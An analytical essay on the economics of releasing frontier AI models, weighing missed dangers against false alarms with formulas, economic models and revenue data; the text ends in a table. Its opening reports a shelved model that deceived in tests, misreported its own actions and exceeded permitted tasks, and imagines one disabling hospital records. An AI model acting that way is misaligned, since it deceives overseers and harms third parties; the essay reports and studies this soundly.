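# Do AI developers keep the benefits of release while others bear the missed dangers?

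## The claim, the counterclaim and the two kinds of error

A company that builds an AI system has to decide whether and when to release it, either to everyone or to chosen customers, without knowing for certain how it will behave once many people have it. The company can err by releasing a system that does serious harm or by holding back one that would have done none. Critics of the industry argue that developers take most of the gains from release, while the public, poorer countries and future generations suffer the consequences of the worst mistakes. A common reply is that needless caution also harms the public more than it harms the developer.

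Both positions are about incidence, a term from the economics of taxation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, define the incidence of a tax as where its burden finally falls once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted, regardless of whom the law names as the payer. Applied to release decisions, incidence means who ends up with a gain or a loss, regardless of who receives or bears it first.

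### One decision and its four outcomes

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported its own actions. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking back. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where it would have handled more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off".

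The outcome of such a decision depends on what the company does and on what the model would in fact have done.

| | The model would cause serious harm | The model would not cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The company releases it** | Missed danger | The company and its users get the benefits |
| **The company holds it back** | The company averts the harm | False alarm |

A missed danger is the release of a system that its developer judged safe enough and that then causes serious harm. Statisticians would call it a false negative. A false alarm, or false positive, is the delay, restriction or withholding of a system that would not have caused the feared harm. (Harm comes in degrees, of course, and a company can also release a system to a few customers or with some abilities blocked, so the four boxes are a simplification.)

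OpenAI's decision belongs in the bottom row, but nobody can say with confidence in which column. The test results are evidence for the left column but don't settle the question, because the model never reached the users whose experience would have settled it. Throughout the debate, missed dangers are easier to identify than false alarms, because they have victims and a date, while a false alarm consists of things that did not happen.

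Either error can affect people outside the company. Suppose a model like this one, working for a hospital's software supplier, exceeded its permissions and disabled the hospital's records. The patients would be third parties, meaning people affected by a system they didn't make, sell or choose to use. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI had probably decided correctly but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide. One reason to share that worry is that the company's stakes may differ from the patients'.

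### The case that outsiders pay for missed dangers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the most widely reviewed statement of the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that had more than 100 expert contributors and makes no policy recommendations. In discussing market failures, they argue that private firms have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. They give the example of a system that makes non-consensual intimate imagery possible, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product.

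Three further conditions make this worse in their account. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Liability law may not correct the imbalance, because a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The harm may also occur outside the country where the developer built the system. Their wording is careful throughout, saying that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" and that the fit of existing liability law is "unclear".

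Faivre and Cen put the claim more bluntly in a list of candidate externalities of AI, meaning costs that an activity imposes on third parties without compensation and that market prices do not reflect. On catastrophic risk, they argue that private firms capture the gains of frontier development while the risks spread across society and future generations. On cyberattacks, they argue that when a new model makes attacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, not on the firm or its users. They add that the possibility of catastrophe imposes costs through fear and precaution even if no catastrophe happens. Their argument is conceptual and shows at most which way the incentives point. They do not measure the gains or the losses, and they concede that the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe are speculative.

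Developers also have incentives to make their systems safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all writing from OpenAI, made the same externality argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but they also described incentives for safety: buyers avoid or pay less for products they know to be unsafe, companies fear lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, and many of their employees care about the consequences. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines one of these incentives in a formal model. Firms that build products on someone else's AI model incur costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider gains by investing in safety. Competition among the downstream firms generally raises that investment further.

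These forces work well for harms to customers, and much less well for other harms. Askell and colleagues use the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault as an example. A buyer has good reason to care about the car's occupants, but a pedestrian in front of the car has no part in the sale, and only the law, reputation or conscience makes the company consider the pedestrian's injury.

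### What 272 experts said about vulnerability and responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to quantify expert opinion on this question. It is a Delphi study, in which panellists give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. It covered 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, panellists estimated how severe the harm would be over five years. They then rated seven kinds of actor, from developers to the general public, on two five-point scales.

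The first scale, vulnerability, combined exposure (how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI) with sensitivity (how much the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred). The second, responsibility, combined obligation, the capability to address the risk, and causal influence over it.

The panel gave AI users and "affected stakeholders" (the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 to 4. These developers scored higher than affected stakeholders on responsibility, at 4 to 5 on nearly every risk compared with 2 to 3. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on responsibility for most risks. The panel put the chance of catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at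 10 percent or higher for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues present those percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than practised forecasters do.

This supports the claim about losses, with some complications. The panel rated developers as moderately vulnerable, through lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation. The best-protected actors were the suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data, with a median rating of 2 on most risks. Users, who presumably benefit from the systems they use, were among the most vulnerable, along with people who may not benefit at all. It is also common for the people exposed to a risk not to be the ones responsible for managing it, as with air passengers, who do not certify aircraft. Saeri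 and colleagues observe that other dangerous industries address this gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

More importantly, the panel did not rate who gains from AI. The study also left out the costs and side effects of precautions, so it can't show who loses from a false alarm. Some panellists nominated themselves, which may have favoured more worried people. Because 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America, the study is weak evidence of what people in poorer countries stand to lose.

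### The case that outsiders pay for delay

The counterclaim starts from the same economics. If most of the value of a useful product goes to people other than its maker, then most of the loss from withholding it needlessly goes to them too. A patient gets a treatment two years later than necessary. A small trader goes without a tool that would have raised her income, and a hospital's security staff fail to find a flaw that a better model would have shown them before an attacker arrived. None of these people had a say in the decision. They are in one respect worse placed than the victims of a missed danger, since they cannot know who they are, and so cannot sue or even complain. (Some writers extend the argument to everyone now alive who might die before slower progress could help them.)

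People can also lose out from a system's absence even if they would never have used it. Faivre and Cen concentrate on harmful spillovers but acknowledge beneficial ones, such as the spread of knowledge. A scientific discovery made with a released model can help people who have never touched it, and its developer cannot charge them for it. On this view, a false alarm is also an externality. A company that expects blame for disasters but not for medicines that were never invented could well be too cautious from the public's standpoint. But the competitive pressure described above pushes the other way, because delay also hurts the company itself. Which pressure is stronger is an empirical question.

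Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that the technology already has useful applications in healthcare, research and education. They also find that adoption exceeds half the population in some countries but is probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They recognize both kinds of error in describing an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

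The loss from any one false alarm is easy to overstate, however. It is the difference between the withheld system and the best one people can still use, for as long as the delay lasts. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, in Israel National News, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that the earlier GPT-6 Astra would drive "a boom of entrepreneurship, of creativity, of economic growth, of scientific discovery". Altman was promoting his own company's product. Even if he was right, his forecast does not measure what the public lost when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had introduced three other GPT-6 models that same month and promised more. The loss will be large in some cases, for instance where no substitute exists or where a few months decide whether a patient lives.

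### Three readings of "developers gain most"

The claim that developers gain most from release can mean that they take the largest share of the total benefit, that they gain the most per person, or that they gain the most relative to the risk they bear. People who argue about the claim often switch between these meanings. The invented figures below show how much the answers can differ. They describe a release with $100 billion of benefits and a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $400 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion.

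| | Total gain | People | Gain per person | Expected loss | Gain per dollar of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's owners and staff | $10 billion | 5,000 | $2 million | $0.1 billion | $100 |
| Users | $80 billion | 400 million | $200 | $1.9 billion | $42 |
| Third parties | $10 billion | 4 billion | $2.50 | $2 billion | $5 |

Users gain the largest share of the total benefit, so the claim is false by that measure. It is obviously true if gains are compared per person, because the developer's owners and staff gain ten thousand times as much as a user. But the per-person claim would be almost as true of any successful company, including one whose products endanger nobody, so it is more about inequality than about risk.

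On the third reading the developer again comes first, but only because it would bear just $10 billion of the $400 billion loss if the disaster happened. If it had enough assets and insurance to pay $100 billion, its expected loss would rise to $1 billion. It would then gain $10 per dollar of expected loss, well below the users' figure. The bargain favors the developer when its capture share (the fraction of the total benefit it keeps) exceeds its loss share (the fraction of the harm it bears). A developer that kept only 5 percent of the benefits would still have a lopsided bargain if it bore 1 percent of the harm.

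The third reading matters most for release decisions because it compares what a decision-maker could gain with what it could lose. On this reading, third parties are in the worst position in the table, although they gain as much in total as the developer.

### Why it matters whose costs count

No amount of testing proves a system safe, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Philosophers of science have long argued that this depends on the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that we demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the point to studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Too many false positives lead to overregulation, which costs industry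 money, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms public health. Critics replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. A developer cannot leave the decision to others, because it must either release the system or not. If the right standard of evidence depends on the consequences of error, it also depends on whose losses are counted. In Douglas's example, industry loses from false positives and the public from false negatives, but according to the AI counterclaim, the public loses from both kinds of error.

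*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation for AI. Let *L* be how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the system is dangerous. Release makes sense when *pL* is no greater than 1 − *p*, so the highest acceptable value of *p*, called the risk limit, is 1/(1 + *L*). At *L* = 100, and starting from even odds that the system is dangerous, the paper's method requires at least 915 tests if the harm would appear at a rate of one in a hundred, and 92,097 if the rate is one in ten thousand. Only the first number is feasible in existing practice.

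A developer's risk limit depends on its share of each kind of loss. At *L* = 100, society's limit is just under 1 percent. A developer that bears all of the loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger has a ratio of 10 and a limit of about 9 percent, which is what critics fear. If it also bears only a tenth of the loss from delay, its ratio returns to 100 and its limit matches society's. If it bears a tenth of the harm and a hundredth of the loss from delay, its ratio is 1,000, and it will hold back systems that the public would be better off having.

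## When a developer's risk limit differs from society's

Suppose that a release brings a total benefit *B*, added up in dollars over everyone who gains, and that with probability *p* it also causes harm *D*. On average society comes out ahead if *B* exceeds *pD*, so its risk limit is *B*/*D*. The developer weighs smaller amounts. It keeps only its capture share *s* of the benefit and bears only its loss share *h* of the harm, so it comes out ahead if *sB* exceeds *phD*. Its limit is therefore

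(*s*/*h*) × (*B*/*D*).

The developer's risk limit matches society's when its share of the benefits, *s*, equals its share of the harms, *h*. If *s* is larger, the developer will release some systems that the public would be better off without, and if *h* is larger, it will hold back some that would have been worth the risk. Evidence that outsiders bear most of the harm is therefore not enough to show that developers release too readily, because we also need to know how much of the benefit outsiders get.

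### What changes when the firm cannot pay

The developer's share of the losses depends on the size of the disaster, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. In an invented example, a release is worth $100 billion, and the developer keeps 5 percent, or $5 billion. The developer has $500 billion in assets and pays for all the harm it causes until those assets run out.

| Harm if disaster strikes | Society's limit | Share the firm pays (*h*) | Firm's limit |
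|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 40% | 100% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

The firm pays for all harm up to $500 billion, so its limit falls as the possible harm grows toward that amount. Beyond that point, any disaster costs the firm $500 billion. Its possible gain of $5 billion doesn't depend on *D* either, so its limit stays at 1 percent. (In symbols, with assets *A*, the loss share becomes *A*/*D*, and the firm's limit becomes *sB*/*A*.) Society's limit keeps falling, and the two limits cross where the harm equals *A*/*s*, here $10 trillion.

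So the same firm is too cautious about a $1 trillion disaster and too willing to risk a $100 trillion one. The second mistake costs society more in these examples. If the $1 trillion disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening, release would bring society an expected net gain of $50 billion, but the firm holds the system back because it would expect to lose $20 billion. If the $100 trillion disaster has a 0.5 percent chance, the firm releases the system because it expects to make $2.5 billion, while society's expected net loss is $400 billion.

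If the firm had $1 trillion to lose, its limit would drop to 0.5 percent. That is closer to society's limit for the largest disaster but further from society's limit for the $1 trillion disaster, so more assets would not always make the firm's choices better. Real values of *s* are uncertain, and the law may make a firm pay much less than its assets could cover.

### A monopolist that suffers one household's share of the harm

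The most detailed economic model of the release decision describes a developer whose *s* is at its maximum and whose *h* is close to zero. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a single developer selling an algorithm to *N* identical households over two periods. The algorithm can harm its own users, for instance by manipulating them into bad decisions, or everyone, for instance by polarising politics. Users allow for the harm to themselves when they decide what to pay, but they can do nothing about the harm to everyone, which grows with the number of other people using the algorithm.

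The developer has no competitors, so it charges the most that households will pay. This price equals the algorithm's value to a user minus the harm the user expects from it, which leaves no consumer surplus and gives the developer a capture share of 100 percent. The developer suffers only as much of the external harm as one household does. With *N* households, a planner who cared about everybody would count that harm *N* + 1 times, once for each household and once for the developer, so the planner's ceiling on expected external harm is the developer's ceiling divided by *N* + 1. In a country of 100 million households, the developer would tolerate about 100 million times as much expected external harm as the planner would. The gap is this large because the unregulated developer in the model faces no lawsuits and no damage to its reputation.

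In the first period, the developer can test the algorithm by selling it to a limited number of people. Guerreiro and colleagues call this beta testing, a term they also use for red-teaming, in which experts look for a system's weaknesses. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. When uncertainty about external harm is low, the developer and the planner both release to everyone immediately. When it is moderate, the developer still does so, but the planner would test first. When it is high, both test, but the developer uses a larger sample than the planner would. After the test, they disagree again over the middle range, where the developer keeps selling an algorithm that the planner would withdraw.

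Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the damage to others. If the developer pays for all the harm households suffer and shares everyone else's beliefs about the risk, it makes the same release decision as the planner would. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society about external harm. An optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and releases too readily. One that is certain its product is harmless ignores the tax because it expects to pay nothing.

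The government could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm and correcting for the developer's optimism. But it would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer would have reason to feign pessimism because pessimists pay less. This is a problem in the first period, when no single tax rate leads developers with different beliefs to choose the right size of test. In the second period, the government can effectively ban a harmful algorithm by taxing away all its revenue.

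The proposed solution is approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the algorithm needs a test before full public release and, if so, sets the maximum number of users for the test. After seeing the results, it either permits full release or orders withdrawal. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator allows and so sells up to the limit.

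A developer also has reason to ignore harm it can't pay for. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) examined a tax on realised harm, capped at the developer's sales revenue. The developer ignored any damage above the cap, for the same reason that the firm's limit in the table stops at 1 percent. A cap set at revenue is much lower than one set at assets, though. If the firm in the table risked only the $5 billion it earned from the release, it could never lose on balance, so it would release at any probability of disaster.

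The case for two-stage approval is weaker outside the model. A cap on users can restrain a developer but cannot make an overcautious one release anything, and the firm in the table is overcautious about every disaster smaller than $10 trillion. The perfect tax can also leave a developer too cautious. Charging a developer for all the harm is right if it keeps all the benefit, but a developer that keeps 5 percent would have a risk limit one-twentieth of society's. In the earlier paper, the developer also chose how far to depart from existing technology. Approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because developers could build riskier systems than society wanted, knowing that the regulator would not refuse a finished product that was worth having. Both versions also assume that the regulator acts in society's interests, but Guerreiro and colleagues concede that real regulators may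 come to serve the dominant firms.

### Waiting to learn and learning by use

The limit *B*/*D* assumes that a developer must release a system now or never. A developer can also wait, and waiting is worth more if the delay will show whether the system is dangerous. In the example of the $1 trillion disaster, if a year's delay would cost a tenth of the benefit but settle the question for certain, society should release immediately only when the probability of disaster is below about 1.1 percent, rather than below 10 percent. The firm's limit falls in roughly the same proportion, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so the firm remains more cautious than society.

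*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a full model on this idea. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after teachers discovered that they were harming students' learning. In the model, every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to let the technology into the least dangerous sectors first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

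In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should, after some point, spread more slowly. The model assumes that damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay now loses little of it.

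In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes introduce it to sectors in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. If the government cannot tailor them, it can still improve outcomes by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

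All of this depends on the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that evidence arrives with time, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which only real-world use reveals the harm, so people learn nothing by waiting.

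His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each, and if the technology is harmful it also causes damage *d* in each, with *d* larger than *b*. The planner multiplies second-period amounts by a discount factor δ, a little below one. If adoption is reversible, full use in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner drops a harmful technology before the second. Adopting is worthwhile when

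*b* − *pd* + δ(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ 0,

or, rearranged, when *p* is no more than (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator at this point, but the inequality from which he derives the cutoff requires a plus.) With damage ten times the benefit and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit rises from 10 percent to about 17. It is worth accepting an expected loss at first for the chance of many safe years afterwards. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption makes sense only up to about 5.5 percent, though a limited rollout can be worthwhile even slightly above 10.

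Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a view close to Gans's. Guerreiro and colleagues quote him as saying in 2025 that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". That is plausible for harms that show up gradually and stop when the company withdraws the product, such as bad advice or a new kind of fraud. It is a poor argument if the first clear evidence of danger would be a disaster, because withdrawing the product afterwards would not undo the harm. Withdrawal is not always possible either, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that the public has downloaded. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and he treats catastrophe as a worry about future systems more than present ones.

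The two positions are closer if a small trial is informative. In Gans's model, giving the technology to a tenth of its potential users gives a tenth of the chance of detecting the harm, so when adoption is reversible, the best choice is to release it to everyone or to no one. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a small sample can reveal most of what there is to know, which makes testing attractive. A small trial is enough to find common failures, but it will miss most rare ones, as the test numbers for one-in-ten-thousand harms showed. Either way, someone has to be exposed while society learns, and people outside the trial may be harmed without having agreed to take part.

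### Two models of firms that use AI

Companies that adopt AI face a similar choice when they decide how much to let it do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend protecting it from attackers. Because the firm's internal controls are weak, it gives more capable systems wider access to its data and operations, which makes a breach more damaging. If breaches are costly enough, a more capable system can lead the firm to deploy less AI.

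Part of the damage reaches customers, business partners and critical infrastructure. Choi sets the total harm at 1 + *e* times the firm's own loss, so the firm's loss share is 1/(1 + *e*). In the financial services example, *e* is 1 and the firm bears half. Cyber risk lowers the firm's chosen deployment level from 4 to 1.84 on the model's scale. A regulator who could control deployment but not the firm's security spending would choose 0.26. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show that a company can limit deployment considerably to protect itself and still deploy much more than the public would want, so a developer's visible restraint is weak evidence that it is being careful enough.

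Choi's firm keeps all the productivity gains from its AI, just as the monopolist keeps all the consumer surplus. This fixes *s* at 100 percent, so *h* can't exceed it, and the division of gains and losses can't make the firm too cautious. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage has the same limitation, since it would not hold for a firm whose share of the gains was even smaller than its share of the damage. These models explain well what happens when firms escape the harm from their mistakes, but they are not independent evidence that developers release too quickly, because they assume that developers keep the benefits.

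The share of losses a developer bears also affects how dangerous its system is in the first place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how much firms check the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In its model, each firm adds checks until one more would cost as much as the firm's own share of the harm it would prevent. When that share is small, firms check too little, and as it approaches zero they stop checking. The shortfall is worse because one firm's checks produce tools and knowledge that others use without paying. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting flow of unchecked, misdirected output a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they propose strict liability and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for it. They only briefly sketch the derivation and do not estimate the share of harm that firms bear.

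Their argument changes how to read the earlier table. Suppose the firm could cut the probability of disaster from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent by spending more on safety. This would be worth $2.5 billion to the firm in every row where the disaster would cost $1 trillion or more. To society it would be worth $5 billion if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and $500 billion if it would cost $100 trillion. The firm pays for all of the safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it will spend too little on safety even in the $1 trillion case, where it is too reluctant to release.

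### What the condition leaves out

Comparing *s* with *h* assumes that the probability of disaster is known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. A firm with a limit of 1 percent that underestimates the danger tenfold will release systems whose true probability of disaster is as high as 10 percent. In the $1 trillion case, 10 percent is also society's limit, so the firm's optimism cancels out its excessive caution. In the $100 trillion case, it is a hundred times society's limit. Even if a developer overestimates risk as often as it underestimates it, the dangerous systems it releases will disproportionately be ones whose risk it underestimated.

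Nobody can confidently put a dollar value on some harms, such as a weakened democracy. If the estimate of *D* omits these harms, society's own limit will be too high. If courts award compensation only for losses they can value, the developer's true loss share is also lower than the share calculated from its legal bills. But a developer may lose staff, customers and most of its market value after a disaster even if no court makes it pay, and these losses raise *h*. Acemoglu and Lensman measure all damage in units of economic output and note that this may not be appropriate for threats to human survival. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones, in which the acceptable risk depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether the benefit of more consumption has an upper limit.

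If a disaster also wipes out the benefit of the release, society gets *B* only when nothing goes wrong, and the earlier limit of 1/(1 + *L*) applies again, with *L* equal to *D*/*B*. For the developer, *L* is multiplied by *h*/*s*, so whether the developer or society is more cautious still depends on which of *s* and *h* is larger. For large disasters, the limits barely change. At $1 trillion, society's limit falls from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, and the developer's from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The formula fails for a disaster that kills everyone, because the people who run the company would each consider their own death a large loss, even though it is a negligible fraction of the total harm.

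## How much of the value of a release developers keep

All the values of the capture share *s* so far are invented. A real value is hard to find because it depends on what a release is worth to everyone who benefits from it, and most of them never put a figure on that. The closest thing to a general answer comes from the history of American business.

### What innovators kept in the postwar United States

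Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. He counted only Schumpeterian profits, which are profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. By this definition, a firm that spends a billion dollars on research and earns only what an equally risky project would have earned has kept none of the gains, even if its accounts show a profit.

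Suppose that a new process cuts the cost of making something from $10 to $6. If every firm could copy it at once, competition would push the price down to $6 and buyers would get the whole $4 saving. An innovator that can keep 7 percent of the saving, which is Nordhaus's central estimate for the first year, charges $6.28 instead. It gains 28 cents on each sale and the buyer gains $3.72. As patents expire, rivals imitate the process and better ones appear, the innovator's share shrinks by about 20 percent a year, to about 2.6 percent after five years and just under 1 percent after ten. Buyers still benefit from the lower cost, so the innovator's share over the whole life of the innovation is much smaller than 7 percent. Nordhaus's estimates of that lifetime share ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

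He obtained the 7 percent by comparing profit margins with productivity growth across all American business outside farming. If innovators kept much of what they saved, margins should have risen noticeably when productivity grew fast, but they rose only a little. He took the 20 percent annual erosion rate from research on how long firms keep renewing their patents. The same data imply an initial share of between 1.5 and 5.2 percent if erosion is 10 percent a year, and between 14 and 21 percent if it is 40 percent. Because the margins cover the whole business sector, they include the profits of firms that bought or copied an innovation as well as those of the firm that made it.

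An average over half a century of innovation may not fit a few companies at the frontier of AI. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a general-audience summary of the paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge extra for it, with pharmaceuticals, where patents can let producers keep a large fraction of the gains. Frontier AI partly resembles both. Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which should help them keep prices up. But Nordhaus doubted that firms selling information could keep much of its value, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Other AI developers can already train their own systems on a leading model's outputs.

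A more basic problem with using his figure as a value of *s* is that a developer has already paid for research and training by the time it decides whether to release a model. If training cost $5 billion and release would bring in $6 billion after the cost of running the model, Nordhaus would count at most $1 billion as captured. But a developer that doesn't release the model gives up all $6 billion. So his 2.2 percent is a poor guide to what a developer stands to gain from a release, and is probably too low.

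### What users would want to be paid to give up AI

For AI itself, the most direct evidence concerns consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity.

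The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, even though a single yes or no reveals little about one person's valuation. The median valuation is the amount that half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
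| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

(The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months: $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion. Nguyen reports on the project's web page, *What is generative AI worth?*, that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

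Half of users would go without AI for a month for less than $12, but a minority would want hundreds of dollars. The mean is therefore $124.50, almost eleven times the median. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but it depends heavily on that minority. Twelve percent of users offered $500 refused it. Counted at $500 each, such users contribute $60 of the $124.50. If the seven offers were evenly spread, only about 270 people were offered $500, so about 33 refusals account for nearly half of the estimate.

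These people may well have meant their refusals, and if they would all have held out for $1,000, the true mean would be about $185. But the offers were hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money by refusing $500. Even if we assume that the people who refused place no value on AI, which is surely too low, the annual total is about $89 billion.

### Do consumers keep most of the gain?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers get most of the value. They compare the $172 billion benefit to American consumers with $14.2 billion, an estimate of what consumers worldwide paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for generative AI in 2025. If we add the two and count all of that revenue as the developers' gain, developers get 7.6 percent of the total. The researchers point out that global revenue is an upper limit on American revenue, so this comparison overstates what developers receive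 from American consumers.

However, the revenue figure is based on a forecast from July 2025, and the industry has grown greatly since. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That would be 37 percent of the sum of their revenue and the $183 billion of consumer surplus. But this overstates their share, because much of their revenue comes from businesses around the world, while the $183 billion counts only the gains of consumers in the United States.

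Consumer revenue alone still supports the original conclusion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers provide more than half of its revenue. That leaves less than $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year, from everyone else worldwide. Even if other developers collected as much again, consumers in the United States would keep more than four-fifths of the combined total, or about two-thirds using the harsh estimate of $89 billion. Their share is this high partly because most people pay nothing. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites press accounts of a company presentation to investors.

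We don't know how much of the value developers keep when businesses use their models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did ask about work, and nearly half of their respondents used AI for their jobs, but an employee's reluctance to give up a tool doesn't measure the employer's extra profit. Anthropic's share depends heavily on how much its customers gain. In the third quarter, it had about $7 billion left from its $17 billion of revenue after paying for computing. That was 29 percent of the combined gain if, for every dollar they paid, customers gained one dollar on top of getting it back, and less than 8 percent if they gained five.

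The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once, but a release decision concerns one new model that people would use alongside or instead of others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and no sign that using several tools made AI more valuable. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, the public gain from one more release is much smaller than $172 billion.

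A developer may gain as much from a release as society does, or more, because it can take customers from a rival. Suppose that a new model is worth $1 billion more to its users than the product they had before, and that its developer wins $3 billion of profit that a competitor used to earn. The competitor's loss cancels out the developer's gain, so society is better off by only $1 billion. For the developer's decision, *s* is then 300 percent. Developers can capture a low share of the value across the whole industry even if one of them captures a very high share from a particular release, and a company's decision whether to wait another month depends on its share from that release. This is the strongest reason not to infer from the Stanford results that developers gain too little to be reckless.

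### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results in November. Companies are legally responsible for false statements in such filings. OpenAI is still privately held, and information about its results comes from journalists who saw or heard about its presentation to investors.

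| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, before stock pay | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result, after stock pay | loss of about $13.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |
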